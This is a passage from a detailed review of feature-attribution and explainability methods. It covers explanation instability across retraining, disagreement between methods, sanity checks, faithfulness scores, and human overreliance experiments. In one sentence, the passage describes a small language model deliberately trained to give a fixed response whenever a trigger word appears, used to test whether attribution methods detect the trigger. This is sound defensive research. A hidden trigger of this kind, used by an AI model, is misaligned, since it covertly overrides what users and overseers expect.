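| Credit card default | 51.1% | 2.3% | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 2.4% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Car insurance claims | 43.4% | 0.2% | 76.6% | 13.0% |

Explanations rarely contradicted each other outright when only the seed changed, but they did so much more often between models of different types. A lender that switches model types therefore has more reason to expect reversed explanations than one that retrains the same type.

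Brunet and colleagues used the same background rows and sampled coalitions for every model, so identical models would have received identical explanations. The differences between explanations therefore can't come from a new random draw. Estimation error can still contribute, because the same sample can produce different errors for different models. If a lender drew new background rows each time it retrained, its explanations would vary because of both the new draw and the new model, and it would need a noise floor to separate the two effects.

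Models could make similar predictions for a person and still have different explanations. On the credit card and insurance data, the difference between models' risk predictions for a person had almost no correlation with the difference between the explanations. But on Give Me Some Credit, people with uncertain predictions tended to get less consistent explanations. A lender that checks only whether retraining changed its decisions could easily miss a change in the explanations.

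*The Attribution Impossibility* simulates how retraining a lender's model would affect the reasons given in refusal letters. The made-up lender had 10,000 applicants and a model with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus. For 43 percent of the 6,602 people refused, the top reason depended on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. The simulation set the correlation between the income features at 0.7, so the 43 percent is not an estimate for real lenders.

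### Which parts of training matter

Training a neural network involves randomness in the initial weights, the order of the data, and often dropout, which temporarily switches off random units. To separate the effects of these three sources, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks for each source while holding the other two fixed, and another 100 in which all three varied. They then took pairs of networks with similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same input, and measured how many of the most important features each pair shared.

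On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap more than changing the data order or dropout did. The pattern was similar for four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. It was weaker on two image datasets, but Apicella and colleagues used a different type of network for images, so they could not tell whether the data or the network caused the difference. They also found that when there were more near-optimal models, the models' explanations did not necessarily disagree more. The number of good models a lender has found is therefore a poor measure of how arbitrary its explanations are.

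Fixing the seed makes a training run repeatable, which is useful for audits, but the lender could just as well have chosen a different seed and given its applicants different reasons.

### Retraining on changed data

In practice, lenders usually retrain because they have new data. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who is refused a loan and told that her income was the main reason. She raises her income, but the updated model relies mainly on her credit score. The first explanation was correct when she received it, but it stopped being useful once the lender replaced the old model.

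They derived a limit on how far a network's weights can move when developers continue training it on slightly different data:

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C$$

$\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the old and new weights, $d(D_1,D_2)$ is the distance between the datasets, and $L$ measures how sharply the old model's loss responds to changes in the input. $\gamma$ is the weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and $C$ is a small constant. A stronger penalty keeps the new weights closer to the old ones. A second result links the movement of the weights to the change in the gradients that serve as the explanation, and the limit on that change is lower for smoother networks.

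Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.01 cut the average change in gradients from 0.201 to 0.010 on World Health Organization data on life expectancy. The models that Meyer and colleagues compared had similar accuracy, so a developer could gain stability with little loss of accuracy. However, weight decay also tends to make the gradients themselves smaller, which limits how much they can change in absolute terms. The twentyfold reduction may therefore overstate how much more stable the order of the features became.

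### Averaging over many models

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes giving up completeness. Its method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. If the gap between two features is not statistically significant, the analyst reports a tie. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 18.7 to 3.7 percent.

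The number of models needed for a 5 percent risk of putting two features in the wrong order is approximately

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between their average attributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. This is the same calculation as for the number of samples within one run of an explainer, except that each sample is now a whole trained model.

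For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so ordering them reliably would take about 120 models. The paper reports that reversals of this pair fell to zero with 50. But the researchers had only 50 models in total, so every set of 50 would have contained the same models and given the same order. By their formula, a fresh set of 50 would have about a 14 percent chance of getting the order wrong, so reporting a tie is safer.

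Averaging also changes what the explanation describes. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged and explains what models trained this way tend to rely on. That suits a researcher who wants to know which measurements help predict cancer, but it is less useful to a refused applicant. If the deployed model uses salary and ignores bonus, the averaged explanation may include both, even though a higher bonus would not change her score. When someone needs to understand the deployed model, the researchers recommend also showing that model's own attributions, with a warning.

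A lender could avoid this mismatch by also averaging the 25 models' predictions and basing decisions on the result. Shapley values are linear, so with the same background rows, the average of the models' signed attributions is exactly the attribution for the averaged model. The averaged attributions would then explain the decision the applicant received. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing the spread across models alongside any such average, since two features can have the same average either because every model uses both or because each model uses only one.

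### Six methods on the same prediction

Analysts can get conflicting explanations of the same prediction by switching methods, without retraining the model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

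Nearly all of them (24) said the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, but they still expected the methods to lead to the same conclusions. Most counted it as a disagreement if the top features differed (21 people), if a top feature had the opposite sign (19), or if the top features were in a different order (18).

The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient×Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The four datasets were COMPAS, German Credit, a collection of news articles, and photographs. For COMPAS and German Credit, the two tabular datasets, they increased the number of samples until the attributions hardly changed, and for COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions. Estimation error can therefore explain little of the disagreement on the tabular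 data.

They used several measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both. Some of the main results were:

| Data | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | All 15 pairs of methods | Negative rank correlation for several people in 10 of the 15 pairs |
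| News articles, top 11 words | Most pairs | Rank agreement below 0.1 |
| News articles, top 11 words | Gradient and Gradient×Input | Feature agreement of 0.61 |
| Photographs, by region | LIME and KernelSHAP | Feature agreement of 0.95, rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

These figures depend heavily on the number of features. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, so any two lists shared at least three, and feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Rank agreement can make similar lists look completely different. If one method puts a new word first and moves every other word down a place, the two top-11 lists share ten words, but rank agreement is zero.

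Estimation error may also have had a larger effect on the results for news articles. KernelSHAP used 500 samples for sentences of about 44 words, while the library's default would have been 2,136. The researchers chose 500 because the attributions changed little with more samples, but even small changes in attributions can change their ranking.

Other researchers have since studied disagreement between methods. Apicella and colleagues cite a broad 2023 evaluation by Müller and colleagues and a 2026 comparison of LIME and SHAP by Parashar and colleagues. The comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP is another example.

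### Whether the methods should agree at all

One objection to this research is that the methods measure different things, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes no sense, because each follows from its own assumptions. To see how well this argument holds, consider a linear risk score that adds 3 points for every missed payment and 1 point for every open loan. An applicant has one missed payment and four loans, while the average person has three of each.

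| Method | Missed payments | Open loans | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | Change in the score for one more of each |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero | 3 | 4 | Difference from a person with none of either |
| SHAP with the whole population as background | −6 | 1 | Difference from the average person |

The methods differ on which feature ranks first and on whether missed payments raised or lowered the score, even though every number is exact. The data scientists were right that the values are not comparable, but wrong to expect the order and signs to match.

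One of them had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a refusal and another in which it counted against it, and concluded that the prediction was trustworthy only if the first was right. But both explanations could have been right. A model may correctly treat bankruptcies as a risk and still refuse, for some other reason, an applicant who has fewer of them than average.

The results from COMPAS and German Credit fit this account. Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely, as did Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly. The same pattern appeared for logistic regression, where the weights are visible and every method can easily find them. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because each method then gives a different false explanation. They had no correct attributions to compare with, so they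 couldn't tell whether the methods gave false explanations or correct answers to different questions.

The objection is weaker as a defence of how people use these methods. Few analysts want to know how a prediction differs from the one for a person with zero income and an age of zero. They want to know which features mattered, and they run several methods believing that each will tell them. If the methods disagree, analysts must decide exactly what they are asking before they can choose between the results.

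### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study to see what people do in this situation. The paper reports 24 participants in one place and 25 in another. About half were data scientists and engineers from companies, and the rest were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network. In 68 percent of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

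Participants chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7 percent for Gradient×Input. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23 percent were that LIME or SHAP was the right choice for tabular data.

Choosing by intuition is risky because analysts often use explanations to check whether a model does something unexpected. If a model relies on race and only one of two methods shows it, a person who picks the list that looks more sensible will discard the evidence. One participant instead took a list dominated by age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

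The study's best-known figure is that 86 percent of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven of these 12 had personal rules, such as preferring the method that was easiest to implement, and five had no answer. The other two participants suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The group is too small to show how common these habits are in the profession, but it does show that experienced users can lack a good procedure.

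### When a disagreement is a warning

Analysts can often tell whether a disagreement matters by comparing what the methods are meant to calculate. KernelSHAP with every coalition and interventional TreeSHAP should return the same attributions if they use the same model, output scale and background rows. If the attributions still differ, there is an error in the software or the settings. A disagreement is always a warning when two methods should match. Sarpong and Commey list other methods that coincide under certain conditions, such as Gradient×Input and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the prediction backwards through a network) for ReLU networks without constant terms.

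Two methods normally disagree if they use different baselines or treat absent features differently, and the size of the disagreement is a poor measure of either method's quality. The disagreement still matters if someone is about to act on a conclusion that only one of the methods supports. For example, an auditor who wants to report that race played no part in a refusal should not rely on a SHAP value of zero if Integrated Gradients gives race a large attribution. Querying the model with only the applicant's race changed is a better check.

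Agreement between methods is weak evidence for the same reason. Gradient and SmoothGrad nearly always agree on a smooth model because they perform almost the same calculation. LIME and KernelSHAP both analyze photographs by switching regions on and off, so if the model responds strangely to missing regions, both can give the same misleading answer.

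## Tests of attributions against a known answer

Neither repeated runs nor agreement between explainers can show that an attribution is right, so researchers also need cases where they know in advance what it should show. Because nobody knows this for an ordinary trained model, they construct cases by erasing what a network has learned, planting a signal in its training data, or simulating data from a formula they wrote. A less demanding test, which works on any model, removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and treats the model's response as the correct answer.

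### Randomising a network's weights

If a heatmap (an image attribution that shows each pixel's score as a colour) reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on several networks, including one trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They randomised that network's layers one after another, from output to input, and compared each new heatmap with the original.

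Randomising the network's weights changed the plain gradient's heatmaps, as it should. Guided Backprop, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the network computes.

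In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a method can fail the check by producing similar heatmaps for a trained network and a random one, even though both heatmaps may be right. If an image contains only a digit on a black background, for example, both networks may respond to the digit. They therefore joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. In the examples they show, Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

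Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in the measurement. A common measure of similarity between images, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two heatmaps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore favours noisy methods, and gradients are noisy.

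Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when the weights of the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on that patch, whatever the weights above them, so the patch should get no attribution before or after randomisation. When they covered parts of the image instead, Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient, reversing the order from 2018.

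Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary diagnostic and reports that attributions from one of its own methods barely change, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Playing the network backward* (2026) again finds methods whose heatmaps keep their structure under full randomisation. A failure is worth investigating, because a heatmap that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't help anyone debug a model. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way, and it can still be wrong.

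### Planting a signal

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps would reveal a shortcut that a network had been deliberately trained to use. The researchers trained the network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after stamping a hospital's tag on every training image from the youngest group. To confirm that it had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other images and counted how often the prediction switched to the youngest group. They required a rate above 85 percent for a model that relies on the tag, and below 10 percent for a normal one. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

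If a model relies on the tag, the correct heatmap highlights only the tag. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between this correct heatmap and the actual heatmaps of tagged images. Identical images score 1, and two random images score close to 0.

| Method | Bone age, model relies on tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
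| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods found the tag when the model relied on it. But they scored almost as high when it didn't, and the gradient scored slightly higher on dogs. The measure may explain part of this, since mostly blank heatmaps resemble each other. Even so, an engineer learns less from a highlighted tag than the scores in the first column suggest. When the planted signal was a blurred background, no method revealed it reliably.

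Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. For the model with the planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had heard that such signals might be present. SmoothGrad made participants less likely to recommend the model, but it didn't lead them to reject it.

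By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) finds that explanations contain a significant amount of information about planted signals, even ones nobody named in advance. Both findings can be true, because a person looking at a few heatmaps may not see information that a statistical procedure can extract from many.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) got clearer results using images of shapes and dinosaurs pasted onto textured backgrounds. In one dataset every object appeared equally often on every background, and in the other the background indicated which object was present. When convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were trained on these datasets, about 95 percent of the attribution fell on the object for the first and about 50 percent for the second. The attributions thus showed which network had learned to rely on the background, even though that network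 was more accurate on its own test images (93 against 86 percent). The difference was smaller for vision transformers, a newer type of network, at roughly 70 against 55 percent.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. Deleting one word at a time assigned all of the attribution to the trigger, while Integrated Gradients assigned it 4 percent. They suspect that the straight path Integrated Gradients takes from baseline to input makes little sense for words, because there is nothing halfway between two words.

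### Simulating data with known effects

Researchers can test attributions more exactly on tables of numbers because they can write the formula that produces the outcome. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) generated outcomes by adding the separate effects of 12 features, plus random noise. They trained neural networks on these data, repeating each setting 200 times. For each feature, they then calculated the correlation between its true contribution and its attribution across 1,000 test cases.

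SHAP-type methods did well throughout, as did Integrated Gradients with each feature's average as the baseline. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients did worse when the features weren't centred on zero, especially for curved effects. Gradient×Input was accurate for straight-line effects but much less accurate for others. All the successful methods tracked strong effects better than weak ones, partly because the networks learned the weak ones less well.

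The plain gradient failed, with correlations scattered around zero. If a feature adds 3 points per unit, its gradient is 3 for everyone, even though its contribution varies from person to person. The gradient did very well on a different task in another of Koenen and Wright's simulations, which was to identify the 10 of 20 features that had any effect. When the effects were linear, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline did worse on this task, because a person with an average value gets an attribution near zero even for an important feature.

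Koenen and Wright conclude that most disagreement between attribution methods comes from the methods' baselines. However, they score the methods by correlation, which ignores constant shifts and so makes the methods look more alike than users will find them. Gradient×Input and SHAP would both score a perfect 1 on the linear risk score from the comparison of methods, even though they attributed +3 and −6 to the same applicant's missed payments. The simulations also leave out correlated features and interactions, which caused most of the problems in the calculations and theorems above.

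Another weakness of testing attributions on simulated data is that the trained model may not have learned the formula that generated the data. Lee and colleagues raise this problem with OpenXAI, a popular benchmark that derives correct attributions from simulated clusters of data by assuming a near-perfect model. In XAI-Units, they avoid it by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network does one known thing.

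Every method tested was accurate or nearly so on a plain weighted sum, but the methods differed when features interacted. The table gives the mean squared error for three methods.

| What the network does | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lets one feature cancel another | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Changes a feature's weight according to another | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
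| Requires all conditions to be true | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.010 |

Lee and colleagues say KernelSHAP's errors come from its linear formula. That can't be the full explanation, because KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley sampling, which averages over random orderings of the features. If both methods used the same baseline, the gap between their results must come from estimation error or a software bug, and more samples might remove most of it.

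The known answer also depends on a choice, because Lee and colleagues derived it by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. The lender's model adds 10 points only when an applicant has both a steady income and a clean record, so removing either one loses all 10 points. If the correct attribution for each feature were defined as the points lost when it alone is removed, both features would get 10, and the Shapley answer of 5 each would count as wrong.

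Hand-built networks are particularly good at exposing software errors. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activations with those at a baseline, should give no credit to features that can't affect the prediction. Captum's version gave them a lot of credit, and its average error was 62.9, compared with zero for other methods. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero.

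### Removing the top-ranked features

Unlike these designs, the removal test can test the model a lender actually uses, and it has become the most common way of scoring faithfulness. Its usual form has four steps.

1. Rank the features of one input by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with some other value.
3. Run the model and record how far its output falls.
4. Continue down the list. The faster the output falls, the better the score.

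Step 2 again requires choosing what to compare the input against, which SHAP's background data and the Integrated Gradients baseline were meant to settle. In the earlier example, the risk score adds 3 points per missed payment and 1 per open loan. The applicant has one missed payment and four open loans, and the averages are three missed payments and three loans.

| Replacement value | Change in score, missed payments | Change in score, open loans | Attribution that matches |
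|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | −4 | Gradient×Input, or Integrated Gradients from zero (3 and 4) |
| Population average | +6 | −1 | SHAP (−6 and 1) |
| Present value plus a random amount from 0 to 1 | +1.5 on average | +0.5 on average | Gradient (3 and 1, the same proportion) |

The choice of replacement value therefore determines which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that, for all linear models, a replacement value of zero makes Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients optimal, while added noise makes the gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. They also scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a standard image network, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value. This dependence is also a flaw in the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the marginal rule beat the conditional one.

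None of the replacements tested was neutral. Those that removed information well produced images unlike anything in the training data, while those that kept the image natural left some information behind. The network even gave confident predictions for images made up entirely of the replacement. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement image for each network that leaves the network's last layer of features at zero, which improves this trade-off.

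Running the test backwards, starting from an empty image and restoring the top-ranked pixels, gave more stable rankings. But 80 percent of that score came from images far outside the training data, so the score may largely measure how soon a picture starts to look normal again.

Retraining is meant to solve this problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced pixels in both the training and test images, then trained a new network on the altered training images so that the test images would resemble what it was trained on. When they replaced 90 percent of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but a retrained network reached 63.5 percent. Most of the fall therefore came from the altered images being unlike the original training data, rather than from lost information.

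When the model was retrained after pixels were removed, removing those chosen by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. Removing the pixels chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a heatmap, lowered accuracy far more than removing random ones.

The retrained network is a different model, however, and it can use features that the old one ignored. The repayment model described earlier relied only on income, although credit limit carried nearly the same information. Attributing its predictions to income is therefore correct. But a model retrained without income will use credit limit instead and lose almost no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and recommend removing features in several stages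 to detect it.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the score itself by blurring finished heatmaps. The blurring didn't use the model, so it couldn't add any information about it. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under a revised version of the benchmark. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, retrained models were 71 percent accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28 percent accurate when a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. Blurring a heatmap groups the removed pixels into connected blocks, which lowers accuracy more wherever the blocks are. The methods that scored best in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark also tended to remove whole objects, which may explain some of their lead.

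### Whether the scores agree

Many other scores for faithfulness exist, and some test very little. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers sometimes score a method by whether its attributions add up to the right total, a test that every additive method passes automatically. More demanding scores can contradict one another even when each is computed correctly.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three widely used scores. Two of them are sufficiency, the fall in the model's output when only the named features remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, the fall when the named features are removed (higher is better). Suppose a model starts with a refusal probability of 0.1, adds 0.5 if the applicant has a low income or low savings (or both), and adds 0.3 if she has missed a payment. An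 applicant with all three problems gets 0.9.

| Reason given | Output with only this reason | Sufficiency | Output without this reason | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.6 | 0.3 (better) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 (better) |

Low income has a larger effect on its own, but raising her income changes nothing while her savings are low. The third score, infidelity, measures how well the attributions predict the change in output when the inputs move by random amounts, and it can conflict with the other two.

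Shanklin and colleagues argue that the standard "accurately reflects the model" leaves such choices open, and that the purpose of the explanation has to settle them. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a procedure that one US bank proposed for picking those reasons, and find that the form and purpose of the notice justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others unresolved. Comprehensiveness would better serve an applicant who wants to know what to fix, at least if she can fix only one thing.

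Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that faithfulness scores agree only partly in practice. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 attribution methods and 17 scores to models that read scanned documents, using eight datasets. Several faithfulness scores agreed moderately or strongly, but the infidelity and monotonicity scores were unreliable. Occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records the change in output, performed best overall. Its high score is partly due to its similarity to removal tests, which perform almost the same operation. Because removal scores also share this operation, agreement among them is weak evidence.

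*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a simple predictor from a method's explanations and checks how well it matches the black box on new data. For a given dataset and model, the resulting ranking of methods had a correlation of only 0.45 with the ranking by a standard removal score. The removal score used 50 random subsets, each containing 30 percent of the features, and replaced those features with their training averages. Like attributions, faithfulness scores therefore depend on settings and have sampling error.

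### From a constructed case to a real model

A clear failure on a simple case is informative, provided the answer key fits the question the method is meant to answer. If an explainer credits a feature that provably does nothing, its users should find out why before relying on it elsewhere. A pass is harder to generalize, because the tests passed so far mostly involve weighted sums, strong separate effects and visible signals, whereas a lender's model may have dozens of correlated inputs with small effects that depend on one another. Lee and colleagues accept that success on their hand-built networks doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

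A test should also check that the explainer doesn't highlight a planted signal when the model ignores it. Suppose 10 of 100 hospital models rely on a tag, and an explainer highlights the tag in 9 of those 10 but also in 45 of the other 90. Only 9 of the 54 models with a highlighted tag, or 17 percent, rely on it. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on spurious features counted both missed signals and false alarms, which makes them a harder test than one that reports only detections. SHAP performed close to guessing in those experiments.

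A lender can build a similar test from its own data. It could add a meaningless branch code to a copy of its training data, make the code match most refusals, retrain the same type of model, and run its usual explainer with the usual background rows and number of samples. It could then repeat the test with a code unrelated to refusals. If the explainer ranks the code first in the first test and near the bottom in the second, it can detect one strong, separate shortcut in that kind of model. It could still miss a weak shortcut, or one spread over several correlated columns.

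## Experiments on whether explanations lead people to follow wrong predictions

Tests that compare an attribution with a known answer don't measure how it affects the person who reads it. For example, a loan officer reviewing a model's refusals may see a bar chart of attributions beside each one. The chart could help her notice a mistaken refusal or make her more likely to accept it. To find out which happens, researchers ask people to make decisions with a model's help, some with explanations and some without, on cases whose correct answers the researchers know.

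### Trust, agreement and overreliance

Papers on this subject use at least three measures. Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, for example how accurate they think the model is. Agreement is the share of all cases in which a person's final decision matches the model's prediction. Overreliance is the share of the model's wrong predictions that the person follows.

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 yes-or-no cases and the model is wrong in 20 of them.

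| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Agreement | 68% | 80% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 76 |

In a yes-or-no case, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer. The officer therefore makes 60 + 12 = 72 correct decisions without explanations and 68 + 8 = 76 with them. If only accuracy were reported, the explanations would seem helpful, even though she now accepts 60 percent of the model's mistakes instead of 40 percent. She would have made 80 correct decisions by following every prediction without looking at the case.

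The explanations made her 10 percentage points more likely to accept a right prediction and 20 points more likely to accept a wrong one, so they raise her accuracy only if the model is wrong less than a third of the time. If it were wrong in 40 cases out of 100, and she still accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates, she would make 69 correct decisions without explanations and 67 with them.

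Many early experiments used models that were much better than the people they advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations seemed to help, and in every one the model alone would have done better than people using its help. In one of them, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1 percent of the time unaided and 74.6 percent with the model, which scored 87.0 percent by itself. Anything that persuades people to follow such a model will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing from it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, so it could not measure overreliance.

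*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) instead measures the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the loan example, this "false trust" rises from 8 of 68 (12 percent) to 12 of 80 (15 percent), which looks much smaller than the 20-point rise in overreliance. False trust also depends on the model's error rate, so figures from studies with different models aren't comparable.

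Stated trust is a poor measure of whether people follow a model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who reported more trust switched to the model's answer more often. That helped them when the model was right, but they were also more likely to abandon their own correct answers when it was wrong. Their trust had no significant correlation with their accuracy in cases where they had first disagreed with the model. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, examines whether explainability raises trust, so it can't settle whether people trusted the right predictions.

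Measuring overreliance requires a comparison group, because a person guessing on yes-or-no questions without looking at the model will match half of its mistakes. A stricter method is to ask people for an answer first, then show them the model's suggestion and count how often they abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did this and found that people without experience of AI were misled in 40.2 percent of such cases, compared with 32.3 percent for people with experience. Written explanations misled inexperienced people most often (73.3 percent), while bar charts misled experienced people most often (59.0 percent).

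### Adding an explanation to a prediction

Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiment so that blindly following the model wouldn't make people more accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for one of three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They picked reviews and questions on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84 percent for the reviews and 65 percent for the LSAT. LIME chose which words to highlight in the reviews. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a prep book, because the team found no software that could produce reasonable ones.

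On the beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 88 percent when LIME also highlighted the words behind the prediction. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer and the LSAT, explanations of the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in overall accuracy.

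For book reviews, by contrast, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent on the model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of those mistakes easy to spot and so learned to be wary of the model. But everyone in a task judged the same 50 reviews, and the model got only eight of them wrong, so a few unusual reviews could also account for the difference between the beer and book results.

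In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without a model and six with one. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

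| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

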